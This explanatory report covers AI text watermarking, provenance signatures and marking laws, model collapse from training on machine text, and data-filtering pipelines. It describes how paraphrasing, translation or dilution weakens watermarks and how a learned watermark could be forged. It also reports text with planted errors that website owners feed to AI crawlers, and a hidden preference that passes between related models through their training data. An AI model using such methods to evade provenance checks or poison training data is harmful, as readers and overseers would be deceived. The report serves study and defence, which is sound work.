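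Watermarks are harder to detect in short or predictable text. If half the vocabulary is green and 80% of a text's tokens are green, *z* equals 0.6√*T*, so 45 tokens are enough to pass a threshold of 4. If the text is so predictable that only 55% of its tokens are green, *z* equals 0.1√*T*, and the same threshold takes 1,600 tokens. Factual passages and code give a model few choices of word. As Anthropic notes, only "Mathematica" is right after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so a watermark has no choice to influence there. The words that state a fact may therefore carry less of the signal than the words around them.

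Light editing usually leaves a green-list watermark detectable. If all 1,000 tokens in a text are green, replacing 200 at random would leave about 800 green, because each replacement can also change the list for the next token, and the text would still score about 19. A complete rewrite removes the watermark, and heavy paraphrasing or translation with another tool can weaken it below the detection threshold.

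Suppose someone pastes the typical 200-token text from the earlier example into a page with 800 tokens of human writing. The human part adds about 400 green tokens, the number expected by chance, and *z* for the whole page falls from 8.4 to 3.8. A detector could find the passage by testing parts of the page separately, but each extra test increases the chance of a false alarm.

### Who can check for a watermark

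A detector with Anthropic's key can estimate whether Claude helped to write a text, but it can't recognise text from Gemini, which has a different key. Checking a page for every operator's watermark therefore requires access to every operator's detector. Operators have a reason to limit access, since anyone who can use a detector can also test which edits escape it. Anthropic has opened its text detector only to groups such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses that have to check their own output.

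It is hard to establish that a model has a watermark without a key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had said was watermarked. The test had worked on a small open model with a known watermark, but it found no sign of one on Claude in ten configurations. A redesigned version found an unusual pattern in Fable's word choices and none in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance, because Fable refused many requests and the refusals were unevenly spread. A later check also found a pattern of similar size in an unmarked open model. Outsiders without detector access mostly have to trust an operator's claim that its models mark their text.

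Watermarks are also hard to enforce on open models, because anyone who runs one controls the sampling step and can leave the watermark out. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) tried building the watermark into the weights by training one model to imitate another's watermarked output. The imitating model learned to produce detectable watermarks but lost the ability after further training on normal text.

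If a model can learn a watermark from examples, someone could use that model to forge the watermark and publish damaging text that appears to come from the operator of the original model. A watermark is therefore weaker evidence of origin when somebody has a motive to fake it.

### What a watermark is evidence of

A missing watermark is almost no evidence that a person wrote a text. Suppose that 30 of 100 pages are machine text, and that six of those carry a watermark that the available detectors can find. Of the 94 pages without a detectable watermark, 24 are machine text, so finding no watermark lowers the chance that a page is machine text only from 30% to 26%. Machine text may have no detectable watermark because it predates the watermark, came from a model that doesn't add one, is too short, or lost the signal through editing.

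A detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular model helped produce a text, but it does not establish who wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) said that communications staff could put an AI signature on press releases they had drafted themselves by using Claude to clean up or translate them. This is right for translations, because Claude chooses every word of the new text, but Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too few of Claude's word choices for the watermark to be detected. A reporter's careful article could therefore carry a strong watermark if Claude translated it, and a page that Claude invented could lose its watermark if another tool paraphrased it.

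A watermark also isn't evidence of accuracy. The test counts word choices, which a model makes in the same way whether its claims are right or wrong. People can also change a marked text afterwards. If an editor changes the year a bridge opened from 1931 to 1932 in the typical 200-token text, and the year is one token, at most two green tokens turn red and *z* falls from 8.4 to about 8.1, so the watermark can still be detected.

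### Signed records of origin

C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a record called a Content Credential to a file. The signer's software computes a hash of the file's contents, adds statements such as which tool made the file, and signs the result with a private key. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the signer's public certificate. If anyone has changed the contents or the statements since signing, the check fails.

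A valid signature proves that whoever controls a particular key signed this exact content. This is stronger than a watermark's statistical evidence, and anyone can check it without a secret key. It does not prove that the signer's statements or the content are accurate. A newspaper could validly sign an article that contains an error.

Who signed a work matters most for trust. Anthropic attaches credentials to images and some other files to show that Claude made or processed them, without identifying the user. A publisher's signature links its work to an organisation with a record of accuracy, which is more useful for predicting whether a claim is true. An encrypted connection already confirms which site served a web page, so a publisher's signature would add most when someone finds a copy elsewhere.

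Plain text has no metadata to hold a signed record of origin. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) therefore accepts a watermark alone for free-form text. For text in a PDF, Word document or HTML file, which can hold metadata, it calls for both a signed record and a watermark. If someone copies the text out of the file, only the watermark goes with it. Taking a screenshot, converting the file or saving it again can also strip the record. The code's signatories promise to try to preserve metadata in files that their systems process, but the code only encourages search engines and online platforms to do so.

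### Marking laws

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form that lets others detect it as AI-generated. New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. Providers don't have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, according to the law firm Cobalt, though the Commission recommends it where feasible. Most of the machine text already on the web may therefore stay unmarked.

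The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with this legal duty. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission's published list does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, three Chinese developers of widely used open models. Providers that don't sign must show compliance in other ways. An open-source licence does not remove the duty, according to Conventus Law's report on the Commission's draft guidelines.

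The code's main commitments on text are:

- **Length.** Signatories must watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, as Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, relates from a Euractiv report.
- **Accuracy.** Signatories must demonstrate low error rates, but the code gives no figure.
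- **Access.** Signatories may limit their text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need. The code's examples include researchers, media and regulators, but not companies that build training corpora or AI search tools.
- **Shared checking.** By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for instance through a standard way to send queries, a public signal that identifies the right detector, or a shared service.

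Shared checking matters most for a system that reads pages from many sources, because the system might not have to approach each operator separately. Operators would still have to grant access.

People and organisations that publish machine text have a separate duty to tell readers when AI generated a text about a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore publish reviewed machine text without a label, and a missing label is no better evidence of human authorship than a missing watermark.

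California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later postponed its start date to 2 August 2026. The act covers images, video and audio but not text. China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, cover text too. They require visible labels in many cases and hidden labels in file metadata, but plain text loses the hidden labels when someone copies it.

### Traces in models trained on watermarked text

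A model can pick up part of a watermark from its training text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a green-list watermark. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures with different shares of this text.

The ordinary watermark test barely works on the new model's answers, because the trace appears only after token combinations the model saw in training. The researchers instead fed watermarked text through the new model and checked whether the model favoured green tokens at each position. They found a trace when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked, a result that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tries. This test required the model's token probabilities. With only its answers, they needed about 10%. If the operator had kept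 the exact texts used in training, 1% was enough even without the probabilities.

The trace became weaker when the watermark's seed depended on more tokens. In one experiment, where all the fine-tuning text was watermarked, a seed based on one token left a very strong trace, while a seed based on four gave a result that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Desyatirikov's reference copy of SynthID-Text also used four tokens, so its traces may be faint too. However, Sander and colleagues did not test that method, and Anthropic has not disclosed how many tokens Claude's version uses. Further fine-tuning on human text weakened the trace but did not remove it.

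Later work confirms the effect and explains part of it. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) found that the trace concentrates where several next words are plausible, because a model changes most at those positions during fine-tuning. *TextSeal* (2026) tested distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. The models trained this way inherited a detectable trace, and the watermark made no significant difference to how much they learned.

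Two other methods mark a dataset so that its owner can later find out who trained on it. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make small edits so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often. They could detect the mark from a model's answers alone when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Perturb Your Data*, use selected paraphrases and report detection at less than 0.001% of a training corpus, but their method needs the model's token probabilities.

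These results don't establish how strong a trace ordinary watermarked pages leave after pretraining on the web. Such pages would be a small part of the corpus, and their marks would come from several operators with different keys. Even a clear trace would only show that a model had trained on some of an operator's output. It would not identify the pages or the claims the model learned from them.

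## What training on machine text does to a model

Training on machine text can leave a faint, harmless watermark trace in a model, but it can also change what the model writes. The best-known risk is model collapse, in which models lose accuracy and variety as developers train each generation on the output of earlier ones. Whether collapse happens depends mostly on what else is in the training data. Developers also train on machine text on purpose, often with good results.

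### Why a closed loop loses variety

The simplest example replaces language with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, a bell curve fully described by its mean and variance. You draw *M* samples from the curve, estimate the mean and variance from them, draw *M* new samples from the estimated curve, discard the old ones, and repeat.

The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the curve that makes the samples most probable, sets the variance to the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. Samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average this estimate is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/*M*. After *t* generations the expected variance is

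$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With *M* = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations and 0.004% after 1,000. With *M* = 10,000, 99% remains after 100 generations.

Dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M* makes the variance estimate right on average, but it doesn't prevent collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, because the errors multiply. If one generation overestimates the variance by half and the next underestimates it by half, 75% is left (1.5 × 0.5). With *M* = 100, a typical run has about 36% left after 100 generations, while a minority of runs with large variances keep the average at 100%. The mean also drifts, so the curve ends up narrow and in the wrong place. In a master's thesis,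 *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) found that this kind of model collapses unless the data grow fast enough or the earlier samples are kept.

When models train on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a village festival, and each model trains on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the next 1,000 documents mentions the festival, and a model that only reproduces what it has seen can't bring it back. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare material early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data. The loss in this example comes from sampling error, but imperfect training and limits on what a model can represent can add further error.

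### The experiments with language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They then fine-tuned the next model on the continuations, a dataset of the same size as the original. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations. The models clearly got worse, but OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later models still retained most of what the first had learned.

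In a second version, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. This is much closer to how developers work, since they normally keep their older data.

Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which probably made matters worse. Beam search tracks several likely continuations and outputs the most probable, so the new datasets contained less unusual text than random sampling would have produced. The models also repeated themselves. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled.

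In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding old data with keeping it. They trained models with 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on short children's stories, had each model write a new dataset as large as the original, and then trained a fresh model. The loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. The larger dataset did not fully explain the difference, because models trained on purely machine-written datasets of the same growing size still got worse over the generations, though more slowly.

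GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so it tested whether later models stayed close to a fixed starting point, which needn't be human-written. Keeping old data worked less well with images. A model of human faces lost quality much more slowly than when the old data was replaced, but details such as glasses still tended to disappear.

### The sum that limits the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The first model is fitted to *T* real examples, and each later model to examples that earlier models generated with fresh noise. Let *C* be the first model's expected error on new data. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the *n*-th model's error is *nC*. With accumulation, it is

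$$C\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,C \approx 1.64\,C$$

The *i*-th batch makes up 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fitted line only 1/*i* as far as it would alone. Its term in the squared error is therefore proportional to 1/*i*². In an intermediate case, where each model trains on a purely synthetic dataset that grows with every generation, the terms are proportional to 1/*i*, and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

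| Generation | Old data replaced | Larger synthetic dataset each time | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0*C* | 1.5*C* | 1.25*C* |
| 10 | 10*C* | 2.9*C* | 1.55*C* |
| 100 | 100*C* | 5.2*C* | 1.63*C* |

The bound doesn't require telling real data from synthetic, and it holds even though the real share falls to 1% by generation 100. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the analysis beyond linear regression. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves a similar result for maximum-likelihood estimation under standard assumptions, provided each generation has enough samples. But it also constructs cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly even when the old data is kept.

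The sum covers only random noise, which partly cancels out. If every model instead shifts some average by the same amount, *b*, in the same direction, the shift after 100 generations is 99*b* with replacement. With accumulation it is *b*(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 4.2*b*, and it keeps growing. Keeping old data therefore slows the growth of a shared bias but doesn't limit it.

### Whether a small share of machine text does harm

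*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) finds that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Larger models generally degrade more when the two kinds of data differ significantly. According to a later summary by Meta researchers, as little as 1% synthetic data was enough to cause collapse in an experiment with a small GPT-2 model.

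Here "collapse" means that synthetic data causes an error that more data from the same mixture can't remove, which is milder than a descent into gibberish. Suppose a model estimates an average that is 10 in real data and 12 in synthetic data. If 1% of the data is synthetic, the estimate settles at 10.02 however much data there is, and its squared error never falls below 0.0004. A million real examples (with a standard deviation of 1) would reach an error of 0.000001, which is 400 times smaller. The mixture has collapsed relative to real data, although few users would notice an error of 0.02. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings of the term in the literature, including unbounded error and convergence on a few outputs, so researchers can disagree about whether collapse occurs even if they agree on what a model does.

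The summary comes from the largest test of the question on ordinary pretraining, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025). It covers more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion weights, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The researchers mixed unfiltered Common Crawl pages with one of three kinds of machine text, all written by a 7-billion-weight Mistral model:

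- web pages rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like English;
- web pages rewritten as questions and answers;
- new textbook chapters, with only an outline drawn from web pages.

Machine text made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the mixture. The researchers then measured the loss on Wikipedia and 14 other collections of English text.

Training only on machine-rewritten web pages was no better than training on the original web text, but a mix of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone when training data was plentiful. Training only on machine-written textbooks was clearly worse than training on web text. A mix with 33% textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with 67% remained behind. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten pages was around 30%, while the best share of textbooks was often below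 5% in smaller runs.

These results contradict a general rule that any machine text harms a model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still states without qualification that even a small proportion of machine text can cause collapse. But Kang and colleagues found some support for the pessimistic theory. The textbook results resembled its predictions, and larger models tolerated a high synthetic share less well.

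The comparison also depends on what counts as real data. In the theory, real data comes from the distribution that the model should learn. Kang and colleagues instead used unfiltered web pages, many of them poor, and tested on mostly cleaner text. Rewriting a messy page may help partly because it cleans the page up. But the raw web's word frequencies matched those of the test text most closely, which doesn't support a simple version of this explanation. The study also covered only one round of training, so it can't show whether small losses would build up over many generations.

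### Why developers rewrite the web

Developers have already collected most of the web text they can usefully crawl. Rewriting those pages gives them more training text, ideally with the same facts presented better. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) report in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that the Nemotron-CC dataset contains two trillion tokens of rephrased text. Their own open dataset, FinePhrase, has 486 billion.

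Niklaus and colleagues tested different kinds of rewriting by training a 1.2-billion-weight model each time, on half rewritten text and half good original web text. They compared average scores on 12 tests with those of a model trained on DCLM, a carefully selected web corpus:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rewritten as maths problems | 15.31 |
| Rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| Rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
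| Rewritten as FAQs | 14.45 |
| Rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM, not rewritten | 13.77 |
| Condensed | 13.17 |
| Rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |

Plain paraphrasing did not beat well-chosen web pages, which suggests that some of the benefit in the Meta study came from its unfiltered baseline. The useful formats reorganise a page's information. But two of the six test categories were maths and table understanding, so the top two formats may have had an advantage. Larger models did not write better training text. A model with one billion weights produced more useful maths problems than one with 27 billion, and Kang and colleagues likewise found no gain from switching from an 8-billion-weight model to a 70-billion-weight one.

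A developer who generates text this way knows the original page, the model and the prompt, and can train small models to find the right share of machine text before starting an expensive run. Machine text collected by a crawler usually comes with none of this information. Its share of the crawl depends on what people publish, and someone may have generated it to attract search traffic or without consulting any source.

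Checking can also make synthetic data better than the model that wrote it, a possibility that *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) examines. Suppose a model answers 70% of maths problems correctly, and a checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 answers, the checker accepts 665 right ones and 30 wrong ones, so about 96% of the accepted answers are right. The checker adds information that the model lacked. Such checking is easy to arrange for arithmetic or computer code, but much harder for facts such as the year a bridge opened.

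Knowing which model wrote a text can matter even when the text looks harmless. Xie and Hu describe an experiment on "subliminal learning" in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate data unrelated to owls, and trained another copy of the original model on that data. The copy also came to prefer owls, even when the researchers had filtered the data. The effect did not appear when the two models had different origins. A developer can therefore avoid the problem by generating the training text with a model of a different origin, but can't check the origin of text whose writer is unknown.

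### Models that learn from one another

Most theories of collapse are about one model that trains on its own output, but the web contains text from many models. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent these models as a network, where an arrow from one model to another means the second trains on the first's output. A stable source never changes, such as a supply of human data or a model that nobody retrains. A group of models is isolated if its models keep learning but no chain of arrows reaches them from a stable source.

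Wu and colleagues prove, for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, that a model collapses exactly when it belongs to an isolated group or receives text from one, directly or through other models. A model can therefore train entirely on machine text without collapsing, as long as everything it learns traces back to stable sources. It can also collapse while training mostly on human data. In one example, three models form an isolated group by learning only from each other, and a fourth learns from human data and from one of the three. All four collapse, however little of the fourth model's data comes from the other three.

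This is less alarming than it sounds, because it describes what happens after unlimited rounds. Suppose the squared error of an isolated group of models grows by 1 each round, and another model takes 10% of its data from that group and the rest from people. That model inherits about 10% of the group's drift, or 1% of the group's squared error, which is 0.1 after ten rounds and 10 after a thousand. The major chatbots are not an isolated group, because their developers train them on large amounts of human text. Models may be closer to isolated in a small language or on an obscure subject, where models could supply nearly all the new pages and developers might keep few old ones.

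### How much human data prevents collapse

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies exponential families, a class of simple models that includes the Gaussian distribution. Such a model collapses when it is trained by maximum likelihood on only its own samples. Adding one outside example to each round of training can prevent this, even if the model generates millions of its own. A mathematical preference for certain parameter values can also prevent collapse, but in one of the paper's examples, only outside data did.

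King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* presents this as a foundation for preventing collapse in large models. But a model that avoids collapse can still be inaccurate, because its parameters keep fluctuating from round to round. For a Gaussian with known variance *σ*², the paper's formula implies that the model's mean has a long-run variance of *σ*²/(2*m*), where *m* is the number of outside examples per round. Suppose people's heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. With one real height per round, the model's mean would typically be wrong by about 7 cm, no matter how many heights it generated itself. With 50 real heights per round, it would be wrong by about 1 cm. A model fitted once to a million real heights would be wrong by about 0.01 cm.

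Jangjoo and colleagues warn that large neural networks, which have far more adjustable weights than these models, work in a very different regime. Marsili calls the process they studied "simple and stylised" in an article by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. The result is a reason to doubt that collapse is inevitable, but developers can't use it to decide how much human text to keep.

### Which assumptions fit the web

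| Assumption | Does it fit the web? |
|---|---|
| New text replaces all old text | No. Archives keep old pages, and developers can train on them again |
| People write nothing new after the first generation | No. People still wrote about half of new articles in Graphite's count |
| Each model learns from unselected output of the one before | Only partly. Many models write web text, and people choose the prompts, edit the results and decide what to publish |
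| Developers can't tell human text from machine text | Partly. Detectors catch much of it, but they make mistakes |
| Random noise is the only error | No. Models can also share systematic errors |

The factors in the first two rows make the web safer than the classic experiment. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues note. At that scale, a common word or a well-known fact will hardly ever disappear by chance alone. A claim that appears on only a few pages still could, and models already struggle with questions that few documents answer.

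The last row is the main reason for caution. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that datasets must grow faster to prevent collapse when estimates are biased. In one example, growing the dataset slightly faster than the square of the generation number was enough, but growing it slightly faster than the generation number was not. If chatbots tend to prefer the most common version of a story, that would be a bias of this kind, because every generation could push in the same direction.

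### Losing variety and losing accuracy

A model can lose variety without becoming less accurate, or the reverse. In the bridge example, 100 documents give the opening year as 1931 and ten, correctly, as 1932. Suppose each new model trains only on 110 documents written by the previous one, and picks each year with the probability it learned from them. Eventually all the documents will give the same year. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the chance of ending at a particular year equals that year's original share, so the loop ends at 1932 about 9% of the time. Averaged over many loops, the documents are as accurate as they were at the start, but any one loop ends with every document right or every document wrong.

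If the model always writes the most likely year instead, 1932 disappears after one generation. Always choosing the most likely answer would improve accuracy on a question where most documents are right. Shumailov and colleagues' examples also contain an error that collapse didn't cause. The first model, trained on real Wikipedia text, described a church as 18th-century and then dated it to the late 19th century.

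The main language-model experiments here don't directly measure such errors. Shumailov et al., Gerstgrasser et al. and Kang et al. all relied on prediction loss, which doesn't measure whether a model's claims are true. Niklaus et al. tested factual knowledge, but only over a single round of training. A lower loss on a mixture with rewritten pages is therefore good evidence that the model learns efficiently, but weak evidence that its claims are more often true.

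The type of machine text probably also affects accuracy. A rewritten page can keep to the facts in its source, but a textbook chapter generated from an outline depends largely on what the model learned in training. Kang and colleagues note that Microsoft's Phi developers, who rely heavily on textbook-style data, acknowledge limited factual grounding and a higher risk of invented claims.

Faithful rewriting preserves the source's mistakes and can give them more weight. If a developer adds one rewrite of each of the hundred travel pages but none of the archive's ten, 200 of 210 documents give the wrong year, 1931, and the probability of 1931 that best fits the data rises from 91% to 95%.

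## What training-data filters remove and what they let through

Before developers train on web pages or rewrite them, they run the pages through a series of filters called a pipeline. Most companies keep their pipelines secret. Two of the best-documented public ones are FineWeb, from the AI company Hugging Face, and DCLM, from a large group of universities and companies. Both start from Common Crawl.

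### One page through a pipeline

In the bridge example, suppose the travel site's page (1931, wrong) is an ordinary article and the archive's page (1932, right) is a catalogue of short entries. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe the steps that both pages would go through:

1. A program extracts the main text from the page's HTML and discards most menus and boilerplate.
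2. A blocklist of web addresses removes adult sites, and a small classifier keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English.
3. Rules of thumb remove pages with too much repetition or an unusual layout. One rule drops a page if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters, and another if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation.
4. A duplicate check looks for pages with nearly the same wording and keeps one from each group at random. FineWeb runs it after some of the rules of thumb and before others.
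5. For a stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, a quality classifier keeps only pages that score at least 3 out of 5 for educational value.

Only the blocklist filters pages by publisher, and no step checks who wrote a page or whether it is true. The travel article would probably pass the first four steps, but the archive's catalogue could fail the third because its lines are short. If all ten archive pages failed and the hundred travel pages passed, a model that predicted the remaining text as well as possible would give the wrong year a probability of 100% instead of 91%.

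The duplicate check wouldn't correct this, because it compares wording and not claims. It computes 112 hashes from each page's five-word sequences, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight hashes in any group match. If the pages share a fraction *s* of their sequences, the probability of this is

$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

The chance that a deduplication filter flags two pages as duplicates is about 77% if they share three quarters of their word sequences, but only 5% if they share half. A hundred travel articles that retell the same guidebook in their writers' own words would all stay in the corpus.

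FineWeb also removes duplicates, but only within each snapshot. Removing them across all 96 snapshots left worse text, at least in the oldest ones. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that survived contained more advertisements and lists of keywords than the 90% that was removed. Because duplicates across snapshots remain, an old page that appears in 50 snapshots can appear 50 times in FineWeb, while a new page appears once. This gives extra weight to pages that have been online for years, many of which predate chatbots, although it wasn't designed to favour human text.

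The first filtering rules left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates reduced this to 20 trillion, and the remaining rules reduced it to 15 trillion. FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion.

### What quality classifiers reward

To build the FineWeb-Edu classifier, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings. Filtering with the classifier raised a test model's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 33% to 37%. The score is useful, but it predicts how Llama 3 would rate a page, and a clear lesson with a wrong date could still rate well.

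In *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used a simpler classifier called fastText, which relies on the words and short word sequences in a page. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages, and kept the top-scoring 10% of pages. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that fastText can score 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 ordinary processors, while a classifier based on a language model needs about 6,000 hours on H100 AI chips.

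The classifier's good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from popular answers on Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, so many of them were machine text. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes the method as contrasting model-generated instruction data with ordinary web text. The classifier therefore scores pages higher partly for resembling a chatbot's answers.

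Li and colleagues had good reason to choose these examples, because a model trained on the resulting corpus averaged 41.0 on 22 tests, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. But *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that a classifier built the same way gave many well-formed, informative pages a score of almost zero. It seemed to treat news articles and other text not in a question-and-answer format as low quality. Other pipelines may have the same bias. *GneissWeb* (2025), for example, uses DCLM's classifier alongside a second one, which its developers also trained partly on synthetic text.

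Some filters keep text with low perplexity. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues found that this raised the average test score from 27.5 to 29.0. Several detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine text, so if a developer used both, one filter could keep the pages that the other removed.

The same experiment tested a filter based on links between pages, which are closer to provenance than wording is. Keeping the top 20% of pages by PageRank, a measure of how likely other pages are to link to them, lowered the score to 26.1. This is evidence against using links as a general quality filter. But the tests mostly measured language understanding and reasoning, so they can't show whether well-linked pages have fewer factual errors.

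### Deliberate errors in fluent text

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested how well filters remove text containing deliberate errors. They collected the output of Poison Fountain, a service that some website owners use to feed generated text of this kind to AI crawlers. Three people checked 158 of the texts and found errors in about 70%. The researchers then ran the texts, along with several kinds of genuine text, through their own reproductions of three filtering pipelines, including C4, which is older and simpler.

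| Share of documents that survived | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text with deliberate errors | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw pages that passed the English check | 33.2% | 46.8% | not given |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Text already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The planted text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than raw web pages did, mainly because only 28% of the raw pages were in English. It passed FineWeb's filters less often than English pages did, and C4's about as often.

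A single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97% of the removals, so the pipelines were not removing the planted text for its errors. Most of the planted text imitates technical documentation, and the rule removed real documentation even more often. DCLM's 0.1% partly reflects how much it removes in general, since it removed almost 99% of the text that FineWeb had already accepted. Of the 27 hand-checked texts that FineWeb kept, 23 (85%) contained errors, compared with 70% before filtering, though the sample is small enough that the increase could be chance.

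When Zhang and colleagues used DCLM's classifier alone, it scored 42.6% of the planted text high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the planted text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb's own pages (1.21 against 1.14), but both are far below the threshold of 3.

Generated text can score above genuine pages because it has the features these classifiers reward, such as complete explanations and an instructional tone. An error usually changes only a few words, so changing 1932 to 1931 in a clear article about the bridge leaves almost every word sequence the classifier uses the same. Text can also score well without making sense. DCLM's classifier accepted 90% of another anti-crawler tool's pages, which contained only strings of words, titles and links, though earlier steps in the pipeline would have removed them.

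A filter could instead use a language model to check each page's claims. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.92. The six did not include the strongest models available in late 2026, which might do better, but running one of those over trillions of tokens would be very expensive.

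### Human and generated comments

Filters can also favour human text without detecting authorship. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), Tripto, Zhang and colleagues compared YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 with comments that 35 language models wrote about the same videos. They joined comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and applied filters for duplicates, readability, perplexity and similarity in meaning.

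The filters kept the most text from the human comments and from comments by several models, each assigned a different aspect of the video. The researchers attribute this to variety. One model commenting repeatedly on the same video tends to repeat itself, and filters for duplicates and similar meaning remove repetition whether a person or a model wrote it. Developers therefore can't rely on these filters to keep machine text out, because anyone can make it more diverse by using several models and varied prompts.

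A quality classifier gave most of the comments generated without assigned aspects a medium rating, while its ratings of human comments varied more. Both groups scored low for educational value. The study shows what the filters would keep, but it did not pretrain a model on any of this text to test what the model would learn.

### Five ways to treat machine text

A developer who suspects that some pages are machine text has five main options:

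| Option | What happens to a wrongly flagged human page | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop flagged pages | The corpus loses it | Accurate and useful machine text goes too |
| Reduce their weight | It counts for less | The detector's scores must be well calibrated |
| Label them | It stays, with a wrong label | The model has to learn what the label is worth |
| Cap their share by date or website | It may go if its period or site is over the limit | Recent events and small sites lose the most |
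| Ignore authorship | Nothing | Machine text gains influence as its volume grows |

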